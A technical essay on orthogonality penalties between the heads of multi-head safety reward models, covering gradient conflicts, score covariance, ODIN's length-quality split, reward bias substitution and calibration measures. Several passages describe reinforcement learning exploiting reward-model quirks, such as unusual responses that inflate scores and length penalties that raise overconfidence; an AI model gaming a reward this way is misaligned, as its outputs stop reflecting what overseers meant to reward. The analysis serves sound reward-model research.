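Measurements from other networks suggest that the richness of a backbone's features depends more on the labels than on the number of heads. Under the expressiveness argument, heads pointing in more directions should make those features richer. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, trained one network to predict four running times for the same computation on a graphics chip. The four labels were almost interchangeable, and the features in the later layers varied in about one dimension. Another network had ten outputs generated from two underlying quantities, and its later features varied in about two dimensions.

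If ten safety labels reflect only two qualities, a backbone trained in this way could likewise end up with two useful dimensions. Pushing the ten heads toward orthogonality wouldn't add information to the labels. But the result depends on weight decay, and in the driving task, networks with too little of it had low errors without such compact features. The networks were also far smaller than a language model, and a pretrained backbone starts with many features unrelated to the safety labels.

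More varied labels can produce more varied features. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, with a separate head for each task. Each task had its own classes, so the network had to learn new distinctions for every head. With n tasks of K classes each, the features reached a rank of up to n(K − 1). Ten tasks of ten classes would give up to 90 dimensions, compared with 99 for a single head covering all 100 classes. The angles between features for different tasks followed no consistent pattern across heads.

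SMORM is closer to a safety reward model. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure rank, but SMORM's gains show that extra heads can improve a backbone without a penalty on the angles between them.

### Orthogonal heads can still conflict in earlier layers

Orthogonal heads wouldn't interfere with each other if training could move h directly. They also wouldn't interfere through updates to a linear layer whose output is h, because each head's update moves h along that head's weights. Most language models apply normalisation just before the head, so even the linear-layer case holds only approximately for them.

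In earlier layers the guarantee disappears. Training carries each gradient backwards by multiplying it by the weights of the layers in between, and this changes the angles. Suppose that an earlier layer outputs x_1 and x_2, and the next layer computes

h_1 = x_1

h_2 = 0.8 x_1 + 0.6 x_2

For example, a toxicity head with weights (1, 0) and a privacy head with weights (0, 1) are orthogonal, but their gradients at the earlier layer point along (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. If the toxicity score is too low and the privacy score is too high, the two heads push x in strongly conflicting directions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers, so nearly all its parameters are in places where orthogonal heads don't guarantee orthogonal gradients.

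### Orthogonal weights do not make scores uncorrelated

The covariance between two linear heads' scores is

Cov(r_i, r_j) = w_iᵀ Σ_h w_j

where Σ_h is the covariance matrix of the hidden vector. Orthogonality makes w_i · w_j zero, which makes the covariance zero only in special cases, such as when the entries of h are uncorrelated and equally variable.

In the two-layer example, suppose x_1 and x_2 are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Then h_1 and h_2 also have variances of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The orthogonal heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) simply read off h_1 and h_2, so their scores have a correlation of 0.8. To get uncorrelated scores, a developer could use (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1):

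Cov = −0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 0

These weight vectors are 129° apart and have a cosine of −0.62, so the squared-cosine penalty is 0.39 for the heads with uncorrelated scores and zero for the heads with highly correlated scores.

*Regularizing CNNs with Locally Constrained Decorrelations* (2016) proposes leaving negative cosines unpenalised, partly because negative correlations seem to be useful in the brain. That version would not penalise the heads (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1). But if h_1 and h_2 had a covariance of −0.8, heads with uncorrelated scores would have a cosine of +0.62, and the penalty would push them away from that value. A rule based on the weights alone therefore can't work for every Σ_h.

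In larger networks too, components with nearly orthogonal weights can produce similar outputs. In *Geometric Regularization in MoEs*, Kim (2026) applied the squared-cosine penalty to a mixture-of-experts model, a language model in which each layer contains several subnetworks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The model had about 130 million parameters and eight experts per layer. Without the penalty, the mean squared cosine was 0.0005 between experts' weights but 0.57 between their outputs for the same token. Across seven penalty strengths, Kim found no significant correlation between the two measures.

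The penalty made the weights less orthogonal. At a strength of 0.01, their mean squared cosine more than doubled, to 0.0012. The experiment therefore can't show how a penalty that separates the weights would affect the outputs. Still, nearly orthogonal weights can produce very similar outputs, as they did here. Kim's explanations include nonlinear steps inside the experts, which linear heads don't have, and inputs that vary in only a few directions, which would affect heads too.

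Two other results suggest the same thing, though neither concerns heads. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) examines Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much larger mixture-of-experts model. Across five layers, how often two experts were active together correlated only weakly with how similar their weights were. The correlation was 0.09 to 0.21 for one of each expert's three weight matrices and close to zero for the other two. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning a model for reasoning and fine-tuning it for following instructions changed its weights in nearly orthogonal ways, but adding the two changes together could still damage the markers that separate the model's reasoning from its answer. They corrected this by removing the part of the instruction-following change that affected the model's features at those markers, which, like the covariance formula, requires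 data about the features as well as the weights.

### A trainable backbone can satisfy the penalty without changing any score

Suppose the backbone can absorb an invertible linear map M, so that it outputs Mh instead of h. If the heads change from W to WM⁻¹ at the same time, every score stays the same:

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh

When the heads are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, some choice of M makes them orthogonal. The easiest choice makes the first K entries of the new hidden vector equal to the K scores, so that each head reads only its own entry.

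For example, let the toxicity head be (1, 0), the privacy head be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (1, 2). The scores are 1 and 2.2. The backbone could output (1, 2.2) instead, with heads (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared-cosine penalty falls from 0.36 to 0, but both scores stay the same for this and every other response, so their accuracy and correlation don't change. In this setting, the penalty changes which of many equivalent models training finds and can change how training gets there, but it doesn't change what the model can represent.

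Andriopoulos and colleagues likewise prove that, in their idealised model without weight decay, any set of linearly independent heads can reach zero error, so two heads can be at any angle to each other except 0° and 180°. With weight decay and two labels that have a correlation of 0.8, the optimal solution splits the correlation evenly between the weights and the features. Orthogonal heads leave all of it to the features, and it follows from the model that producing the same scores then incurs a 12% larger weight-decay penalty.

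Real backbones also can't absorb every map exactly, because the normalisation step before the head fixes the overall scale of h and alters the effect of any map that stretches some directions more than others. Adding a trainable linear layer between the backbone and the heads would solve this. Nearly parallel heads are harder to separate, because M has to stretch the small difference between them. For heads of equal length 10° apart, it must stretch one direction about 11 times as much as another, which may take a long time to learn.

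If the penalty mainly affects the path of training, its benefits should appear early. Bansal and colleagues found that orthogonality helped image networks at the start of training but had little effect or did slight harm near the end. They reduced the penalty in stages and switched it off after 120 passes through the data. Their penalty covered the networks' hidden layers, so the timing may differ for a penalty on a few heads.

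### With a frozen backbone, the constraint is real

The expressiveness argument doesn't apply to a frozen backbone, because a frozen backbone can't absorb a linear map either. Each head has a weight vector that best fits its own labels, and a penalty that moves the head away from that vector usually increases its error.

An orthogonality penalty meant to protect the weaker head can harm that head the most. In an example with two uncorrelated features of variance 1, the heads (1, 0) for toxicity and (0.6, 0.8) for privacy predict their labels perfectly, and the labels have a correlation of 0.6. A strong penalty forces the heads to a right angle. If each head turns by 18°, each fails to explain 10% of the variance in its labels. If the toxicity loss has a much larger weight, the toxicity head barely moves, so the privacy head turns by 37° and fails to explain 36% of the variance in its labels.

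With thousands of features, the heads can become orthogonal more easily, by putting opposite weights on a feature that barely varies. Suppose a third feature has a standard deviation of 0.01. Changing the heads to (1, 0, 0.775) and (0.6, 0.8, −0.775) makes them almost exactly perpendicular. On ordinary responses the extra weights typically change each score by less than 0.01, so the scores remain about as correlated as before. But if an unusual response gives the third feature a value of 3, the toxicity score rises by 2.3 and the privacy score falls by 2.3. Reinforcement learning searches for responses with high scores, so it could find and exploit such cases. Weight decay on the heads would discourage these extra weights.

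A similar effect may explain why ArmoRM's heads were nearly perpendicular on average even though many of their scores were highly correlated. Linear regression estimates weights least precisely for the features that vary least. Noise in those weights can make two heads' weight vectors look unrelated while hardly affecting the heads' scores.

All of this assumes linear heads. *IntelliAsk* puts transformer heads on a frozen 20-billion-parameter model, and each head's final weights apply to features computed by that head. A penalty on the angle between those weights wouldn't stop the heads from giving similar scores.

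## What happened when such penalties were tried?

*ODIN* tested a penalty on head weights in a reward model with two heads, one for quality and one for length. The penalty made little difference. Nearly all of the model's improvement came from another loss term, which acts on the heads' scores instead of their weights. This is the best direct evidence available, since there seems to be no published test of such a penalty on a reward model with several safety heads.

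### Splitting length from quality

Human raters tend to favour longer responses. A reward model learns this preference, and a language model trained against that reward model then writes longer answers that are no better. ODIN trained a separate length head alongside the quality head, then discarded the length head before reinforcement learning.

The ranking part of the loss is a Bradley-Terry loss on the sum of two scores, r_Q for quality and r_L for length:

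L_R = −log σ(r_Q(winner) + r_L(winner) − r_Q(loser) − r_L(loser))

With linear heads, the sum of the scores is (w_Q + w_L) · h, which a single head with weights w_Q + w_L would also produce. Two heads therefore have no more capacity than one, contrary to what the team expected, and the ranking loss is the same however the total weight is divided between them.

A second term settles the division:

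L_L = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation over a batch of responses, and length is the number of tokens. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score rises exactly in line with length and the quality head's score has no correlation with it. The third term is the orthogonality penalty, so the full loss is

L = L_R + λ_L (L_L over winners + L_L over losers) + λ_O |w_Q · w_L|

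The team set both strengths, λ_L and λ_O, to 1.

Suppose the winning response outscores the other by 1.5 in total, with 0.9 coming from the length head and 0.6 from the quality head. The full model predicts that 82% of raters would choose the winner. The quality head alone predicts 65%, and only its score affects the language model's training.

The backbone was Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, and the team trained all of its parameters. The data came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and annotated. Where people had ranked several responses to a prompt, the team used every pair, so four ranked responses gave six comparisons. This produced 22,065 training examples. The team made three passes over the data, tried three learning rates for both the ordinary reward model and ODIN, and kept the most accurate version of each.

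### What each term contributed

The team compared an ordinary single-head model with two versions of ODIN, with and without the orthogonality penalty. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is 1 if longer responses always score higher and −1 if they always score lower.

| Reward model | Pearson correlation with length | Kendall's τ with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, winner longer | Accuracy, loser longer |
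|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 0.451 | 0.422 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Two heads, length loss only | −0.05 | −0.04 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| Two heads, length loss and orthogonality penalty | −0.03 | 0.008 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The length loss removed almost all of the correlation without lowering overall accuracy. Adding the orthogonality penalty brought the correlation (τ) slightly closer to zero but lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points. When the losing response was longer, the length loss raised accuracy by 5.5 points and the penalty added only another 0.6. When the winning response was longer, the penalty lowered accuracy by 0.9 points.

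(The single-head model's τ may be wrong. Spearman's rank correlation is usually larger than Kendall's on the same data, but the paper gives 0.338 for Spearman's and 0.422 for Kendall's, so the two may be swapped. The fall would be large either way.)

The differences measured with the penalty are so small that they could easily be due to chance. The team reports one result for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 70% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. The table therefore can't show whether the penalty helps slightly, hurts slightly or has no effect.

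The comparison also lacks a version with the orthogonality penalty but no length loss, so we can't tell what the penalty does by itself. The paper doesn't report the angle between the heads either, and they may have been close to perpendicular before the team added the penalty.

The penalty's effect should also be small for a mathematical reason. Once the length loss has made one head track length and the other ignore it, the two heads' scores can't be strongly correlated with each other. If the length head has a correlation of 0.95 with length and the quality head has none, the correlation between the two heads is at most √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31. The penalty can still change the angle between the heads' weights, but there is little score correlation left to remove.

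### The quality head still favours longer responses

Raters chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. That share and the accuracies in the last two columns of the table imply that the single-head model chose the longer response in about 78% of pairs, compared with about 74% with the length loss and about 73% with both terms. ODIN's quality head therefore picked the longer response more often than the raters did, which the correlations don't show.

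Some preference for longer responses is reasonable, because they are often better. But a head that was right 69% of the time, whether the longer or the shorter response was better, would pick the longer one in only 56% of cases.

A head can favor the longer response to each prompt and still show no overall correlation between score and length, because that correlation mixes responses to different prompts. Suppose one prompt asks for a fact and gets responses of 50 and 100 tokens, which score 1 and 2. Another asks for an essay and gets responses of 500 and 600 tokens, which score 0.84 and 1.84. The longer response to each prompt scores higher, but the correlation across all four responses is about zero because the essays are much longer than the factual answers and score slightly lower on average.

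ODIN's loss doesn't prevent this. As written, it measures correlation among the winners in a batch and separately among the losers, so it never compares the lengths of two responses to the same prompt. The ranking loss also allows the offset, because it depends only on score differences within a prompt. The team didn't measure correlations within prompts, so this explanation is only a possibility.

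Developers of safety heads could make the same mistake. Privacy and toxicity scores might be uncorrelated over a whole dataset but strongly correlated among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones reinforcement learning compares.

### Language models trained on the quality head

The team used the quality head to train Vicuna-7B on 7,494 prompts with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. For comparison, they trained models against the ordinary reward model and let these use extra settings, such as an explicit length penalty.

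GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with those of the original Vicuna. The win score is 50 plus the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the team compared the best win scores at each average length. ODIN's models scored higher than both sets of baselines wherever the average length was at least 210 tokens. Eight students also compared selected models whose answers were similar in length, using 60 prompts for each comparison. They preferred ODIN's models in every comparison, by the widest margin for the longest answers.

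This is fairly good evidence for ODIN as a whole, but weak evidence about the orthogonality penalty. The student study compared the full method with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, so it didn't isolate either of ODIN's extra loss terms. The team did train models with and without the orthogonality penalty. They plot the win scores without giving the numbers, and conclude that the penalty led to "even better RL policies".

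That conclusion is probably too strong. If a model wins on half of the 300 prompts and loses on a fifth, its win score is 80, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The team also evaluated up to three checkpoints from each run and tried many settings. The best result at each length is therefore partly due to luck, and it tends to rise as more models are evaluated.

### Can removing one bias strengthen another?

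A reward model usually has several biases, and the features it favours are often correlated. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that removing one bias can therefore make a language model exploit another.

The main experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens, and each setting was run with four random seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and in this experiment the model also stated how confident it was.

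| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean length in tokens | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

Responses became shorter, as intended, but the strongest penalty also made the model less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

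The harm is clear, but its cause is less clear. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The fall in accuracy also varied a lot between seeds. At the strongest penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The team acknowledges that it didn't directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. Stated confidence may instead have risen because the model was learning to be brief.

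The mathematics shows how such side effects can arise. Suppose length and confidence vary normally among the starting model's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The reward is 0.5 times length plus some multiple of confidence, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model has strength 1. Removing length from the reward then changes average confidence by

−0.5 × (correlation between length and confidence)

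When the reward for length is removed, average confidence rises by 0.2 if length and confidence have a correlation of −0.4, and falls by 0.2 if the correlation is +0.4, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. In the first case, the reward for length had lowered confidence by favoring longer responses, which tend to be less confident.

A fixed test set for reward models doesn't measure the correlation that matters here, which is the one among the starting model's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models for which one edited reward model gets identical results on any fixed test set. Training with that reward model improves the first model without side effects and improves the second but causes side effects. It makes the third worse by shifting it to another bias, and the fourth worse without any such shift. To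 tell these cases apart, developers have to examine the language model's responses after training.

### Testing two other ways to remove length bias

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias, though not ODIN's. They generated 64 responses to each prompt and used five reward models to select the best, before and after each correction.

One correction, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. On a set of general prompts, this cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all the responses were pooled, but raised it from 0.103 to 0.116 among responses to the same prompt. Four of the five reward models ended up favouring shorter responses. The same gap between pooled and within-prompt correlations might explain ODIN's accuracies.

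The other correction is closer to an orthogonality penalty. It estimates a direction u in the hidden vector by comparing long and short responses to the same prompt, then removes the part of h that lies along u. If u has length 1, the new score is

w · (h − (h · u) u) = (w − (w · u) u) · h

For a linear head, removing u from the hidden vector is therefore the same as making the head's weights orthogonal to u. Here u comes from data about responses, while ODIN's penalty uses the weights of another head.

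This correction brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models, reducing its average magnitude from 0.103 to about 0.035. For four of the models, the newly selected responses beat the old ones in 51.5% to 54.4% of length-adjusted comparisons. For the fifth, which had already slightly favoured shorter responses, they won 46.2%.

These gains are small, and three of the people who ran the retest had helped develop the method. Still, they suggest that orthogonality is more useful when the direction comes from measured differences between responses. Some correlation remained, as the covariance formula would predict, since other features of h can also vary with length.

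### How far does the criticism apply to ODIN?

Lamparth and colleagues list ODIN among the methods that try to separate length from quality. They want evidence that such a method improves the trained language model's responses without increasing other biases, such as overconfidence and telling users what they want to hear. None of the 30 works in their survey provides both. In five, the trained model's responses or the selected responses got worse in at least one setting. Twelve others measured an improvement but didn't track enough other biases, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on responses.

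ODIN's experiments meet the first half of that standard. GPT-4 and the students both judged answers of similar length from the trained models, which makes the improvement more believable. But the experiments didn't measure stated confidence or agreement with users' mistakes.

Another ODIN result is mildly reassuring. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its models scored about 34.6%, compared with about 33.8% for models trained against the ordinary reward model and 32.7% for the original Vicuna. However, ODIN used a multiple-choice version of the test. In the experiment with the length penalty, multiple-choice accuracy also held steady while accuracy on open questions fell, so ODIN's result doesn't rule out a similar fall.

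### Keeping the length head

Sometimes the longer answer is better. Lamparth and colleagues cite results from Bu and colleagues (2025), who found that separating length with two heads lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. ODIN's error rate rose less sharply when the winner was longer, from 13.2% to 17.6%.

Bu and colleagues propose an adaptive correction instead. A simple way to make ODIN adaptive would be to keep the length head and let the prompt set its weight:

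r = r_Q + a(prompt) × r_L

A request for a detailed report might get a weight of 0.8, and a request for the name of a capital city a weight of 0. ArmoRM's gating network also sets its weights according to the prompt. An adaptive ODIN would be closer to a safety reward model than the original is, because both heads would still affect the reward, but their differing scales would become a problem again.

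*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) changes the training data instead of adding a separate head. It describes ODIN as a special case that handles one known bias, and points out that developers can't list every bias in advance. The method adds training pairs in which one response answers the prompt and the other answers a different prompt, and labels the relevant response as the winner. Length, formatting and stock phrases then appear about equally often in winners and losers. This raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. The method suits features that should never affect the score, and no safety dimension is such a feature.

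### Why safety heads are a harder case

ODIN can discard whatever its length head learns, but a safety reward model needs all of its heads. Any information that a penalty removes from the privacy head is therefore a loss unless another head uses it properly. Some information also belongs in two heads. For example, both the privacy and toxicity heads should give a low score to a response that mocks someone by revealing their medical history.

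Length is also unusually easy to measure, because a program can count the tokens in every response without error. Every batch therefore gives ODIN a full set of labels. With 128 responses and no true relationship, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.09. In ArmoRM's training data, a batch of 128 would contain only about seven responses with a safety label, and the typical chance correlation would be about 0.4. A loss term based on correlations between sparsely labelled safety dimensions would mostly reflect noise, unless developers used much larger batches or averaged over many of them.

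ODIN's method transfers most directly to a bias that all the safety heads share. Refusals are often short, so privacy, toxicity and discrimination heads might all learn to favour short responses. A developer could add a length head to absorb that preference and discard the length head after training. This would not push the safety heads away from each other. However, the corrected heads may score a short refusal too low when it is the right response, which is the same risk Bu and colleagues found with long answers.

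## When does the penalty help calibration, and when does it harm it?

An orthogonality penalty can improve calibration when one head has come to rely on another head's features and the two harms stop occurring together once the model is in use. It harms calibration when the harms really do occur together, because good heads then have to overlap. A developer can't tell which case applies from the training data alone. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of calibration in a safety reward model with and without the penalty (ODIN's tests measured accuracy and correlation with length), so the evidence consists of worked examples and results from other kinds of model.

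### Measuring the three kinds of calibration

For a single head, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the head's predictions into bins and compares the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of responses in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |observed_m − predicted_m|

Here is an invented privacy head, tested on 1,000 responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

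| Responses in bin | Average predicted chance of being safe | Share labelled safe | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

The ECE is 0.07. That sounds small, but in the largest bin the head predicts 30 leaks and there are 60.

A head can have a low ECE without being useful. 73% of these responses are safe, so a head that predicted 0.73 for every response would have an ECE of zero but couldn't rank them. Small bins also inflate ECE. If the true rate in a bin of 100 responses is 70%, the observed share typically differs from it by about 4 points by chance.

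When heads are trained on pairs, their calibration should be measured with every pair counted in both orders, as in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models. If the preferred response always came first, the observed frequency would be 100% in every bin, and a perfectly calibrated prediction of 73% would look 27 points too low. Developers should also report ECE separately for each safety head, because an average over heads can hide a poorly calibrated one. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports ECE separately for five sets of preferences, including helpfulness and harmlessness.

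ECE can't detect miscalibration between heads, where the same score stands for harms of different severity. A developer can test for it by asking people to rate harms from both heads' dimensions on one severity scale, then comparing the average ratings at the same score. If responses that score 0.3 average 7 out of 10 for privacy harm and 3 out of 10 for toxic harm, the heads are 4 points apart at that score. Averaging these gaps over the range of scores gives a single measure.

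Bradley-Terry heads don't share a zero point. *RewardUQ* adds a loss term that keeps each head's scores centred on zero, but this zero is a convention and doesn't correspond to any level of severity. Scores can also differ in spread. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of their five preference sets and scored the same harmlessness data with all of them, and the scores differed in both average and spread. A penalty on the angles between heads changes neither the zero point nor the spread. The Frobenius form also pushes every head's norm towards 1, but equal norms give equal spreads only if the features vary equally in every direction.

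To check joint calibration, the developer multiplies each response's predicted chances of failing on privacy and on toxicity, averages the products, and compares the result with the share of responses that failed on both. This assumes that the two failures are independent once the features of the response are known. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses have a 50% chance of failing on each dimension, and the other 900 have a 5% chance. The expected number of joint failures is 25 + 2.25, or about 27. If the privacy head instead predicted a 9.5% chance of failure for every response, its ECE would be zero, because 9.5% of responses do fail on privacy, but the predicted number of joint failures would drop to about 9.

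### When the dimensions really overlap

The simplest case where the penalty harms calibration is the earlier example of a frozen backbone and two labels with a correlation of 0.6. Turning both heads equally until their weights were at right angles left 10% of the variance in each label unexplained. The features in that example are whitened (uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1), so the correlation between two heads' scores equals the cosine of the angle between their weights.

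Each head's correlation with its own label drops from 1 to 0.949. If the scores are normally distributed, the head then ranks about 90% of random pairs correctly, down from 100%.

For any true correlation ρ, the unexplained share is

(1 − √(1 − ρ²)) / 2

and the share of responses in the better half on both dimensions is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

| True correlation | Angle between the best heads | Turn forced on each head | Variance each head loses | Responses truly in the better half on both | Share predicted after the penalty |
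|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72.5° | 8.7° | 2.3% | 29.8% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 53.1° | 18.4° | 10% | 35.2% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 32.1° | 28.2% | 42.8% | 25% |

At a correlation of 0.3, each head's calibration is only slightly worse, but the joint prediction is already off by almost 5 points. A developer who checked the heads one at a time would probably miss this error.

The error is much larger for rare failures, which matter most for safety. Suppose a response fails on a dimension if it is among the worst 5%. With a correlation of 0.6, about 1.6% of responses fail on both dimensions. Uncorrelated scores imply 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, so the penalised model predicts only about a sixth of the joint failures that occur.

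The form of the penalty determines whether each head stays calibrated on its own. The squared-cosine form ignores length, so the main loss can shrink the head's weights by 5%. The head is then calibrated, and an extra point of score goes with an extra point of the true grade. The Frobenius form keeps the norm of the weights near 1, so an extra point of score goes with only 0.949 of a point of the true grade, which makes the head mildly overconfident.

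Real features aren't whitened, so the penalty could raise or lower the joint estimate, and the angles alone aren't enough to predict which. A trainable backbone might also compensate for the penalty and leave every score unchanged.

### When a head has borrowed another head's features

The penalty helps calibration in the earlier example, where the privacy head relies on rudeness because most leaky responses in training are also rude. Let each response have a privacy grade and a toxicity grade, both with mean 0 and variance 1, where higher means safer. The frozen backbone provides two features: the privacy grade plus random noise of equal variance, and the exact toxicity grade, which in effect measures politeness. The grades have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data but are unrelated in use.

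The toxicity head's best weights are (0, 1). Least squares gives the privacy head weights of (0.26, 0.59), with more than twice as much weight on politeness as on privacy. These weights are the best fit to the training data, where politeness is a less noisy signal of privacy than the privacy feature itself. The two heads' weight vectors are only 24° apart.

Suppose a strong penalty turns the privacy head until it is at a right angle to the toxicity head, which does not move. The privacy head can then use only its own feature, and its best weights are (0.5, 0).

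| Privacy head | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the privacy grade, no penalty | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Correlation with the privacy grade, penalty | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Change in grade per point of score, no penalty | 1 | 0.54 |
| Change in grade per point of score, penalty | 1 | 1 |

In use, the penalised head is both more accurate and better calibrated. For example, a polite response that reveals an address might have a privacy grade of −2 and a toxicity grade of 2. Ignoring noise, the unpenalised head scores this response 0.65, which is safer than average, while the penalised head scores it −1.

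The penalty also improves the joint estimate. In use, 25% of responses are in the better half on both dimensions. Both heads' scores are above their medians for 41% of responses without the penalty and 25% with it.

This result depends on the privacy head being the one that turns. If both heads turned by the same amount, the privacy head's correlation in use would rise only to 0.64, and the toxicity head's would fall from 1 to 0.74. The toxicity head would acquire a negative weight on the privacy feature, so it would score a response as more polite if it leaked private information. Plain gradient descent turns the head with smaller weights further, which is the privacy head here, but nothing in the penalty identifies which head was relying on the other's feature. The example also assumes that privacy and politeness lie along perpendicular directions in the hidden vector. If they didn't, making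 the privacy head perpendicular to the toxicity head wouldn't isolate the privacy feature.

On held-out data that resembles the training set, the penalty lowers the correlation from 0.86 to 0.71, so a developer who used that data to choose the penalty's strength would set it to zero. The penalty's benefit can be measured only on data in which one harm occurs without the other, such as polite responses that leak information and rude responses that reveal nothing.

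### Are real safety dimensions at right angles?

The closest recent measurements come from inside ordinary language models. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. They worked with attention heads, which move information between tokens and are unrelated to the heads of a reward model.

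For each attention head and each value, the team trained a linear probe to tell good responses from bad ones. For each value, they kept the 15% of attention heads with the most accurate probes. When an attention head was kept for two values, they measured the angle between its two directions. The table gives the average angles.

| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and honesty | Helpfulness and honesty |
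|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.8° | 93.8° | 83.5° |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 65.9° | 94.4° | 83.1° |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 71.7° | 87.2° | 79.8° |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 69.1° | 88.6° | 79.0° |

Harmlessness and honesty are close to perpendicular on all four models. (The paper's main text says helpfulness and honesty are the closest to perpendicular, but its measurements contradict this.) Harmlessness and helpfulness clearly overlap, with average angles of 64° to 72° between them. Those angles are very unlikely to be chance, because an attention head's output in these models has 128 entries, and two random directions in 128 dimensions are typically within about 5° of a right angle.

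The two values also share many attention heads. In the larger Llama model, 86 of the roughly 154 heads on the harmlessness list were also on the helpfulness list, compared with about 23 expected by chance.

If the best directions for two reward heads on whitened features were 64° to 72° apart, and we forced them to a right angle, each head would explain about 3% to 5% less of the variance in its label. This loss is small, but the loss for the joint estimate would be larger.

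This is weak evidence about privacy and toxicity heads. The probes for the three values came from three different datasets, so the angles may be near 90° partly because the questions and answers were unrelated. Angles between probes, like those between reward heads, also depend on how the features vary. The study treats harmlessness as a single value, whereas a safety reward model splits it into parts that probably overlap more than harmlessness and honesty do. A slur, for example, is both toxic and discriminatory. Nadaf found angles of 17° to 70° between ArmoRM's directions, which also suggests overlap, though these angles depend on how the features vary too.

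### Evidence from ensembles

Most experiments on diversity penalties and calibration use ensembles, in which several networks or heads predict the same thing and the system averages their answers. The older results look encouraging at first.

*Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization* (Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay, 2022) tests two penalties for training ensembles of five image classifiers that share different amounts of their weights. One penalty makes members disagree about the wrong answers, and the other makes their weight vectors orthogonal. The table gives ECE on clean and heavily corrupted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

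| Ensemble | No penalty, clean / corrupted | Diverse predictions, clean / corrupted | Orthogonal weights, clean / corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.032 / 0.126 | 0.023 / 0.166 |
| Shared lower layers | 0.035 / 0.234 | 0.024 / 0.180 | 0.032 / 0.225 |
| Nearly all weights shared | 0.097 / 0.285 | 0.032 / 0.171 | 0.022 / 0.182 |

The middle row is the closest to a reward model with several heads, and there the orthogonality penalty did almost nothing. Its improvement on corrupted images, from 0.234 to 0.225, is smaller than the variation between runs, and the members' predictions remained very similar. The penalty helped a lot when the members shared nearly all their weights. Mehrtens and colleagues suspect that this design makes it hard to rewrite the weights without changing the predictions, so the penalty had to change what the members computed. That fits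 the earlier argument that a flexible backbone can satisfy the penalty without changing the predictions.

Penalising similar predictions had a larger but mixed effect. On CIFAR-100, it raised the separate networks' ECE on clean images from 0.055 to 0.128 and lowered it on corrupted images from 0.058 to 0.032. The penalty probably makes the ensemble less confident on all images. This helps calibration when corruption has made the ensemble overconfident, but harms it otherwise.

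ECE values as high as 0.285 are surprising. The team says it rescaled each ensemble's confidence separately for every level of corruption before measuring ECE, and a rescaling fitted that way should bring average confidence close to accuracy. The comparisons between methods may still hold, but it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain after a good rescaling.

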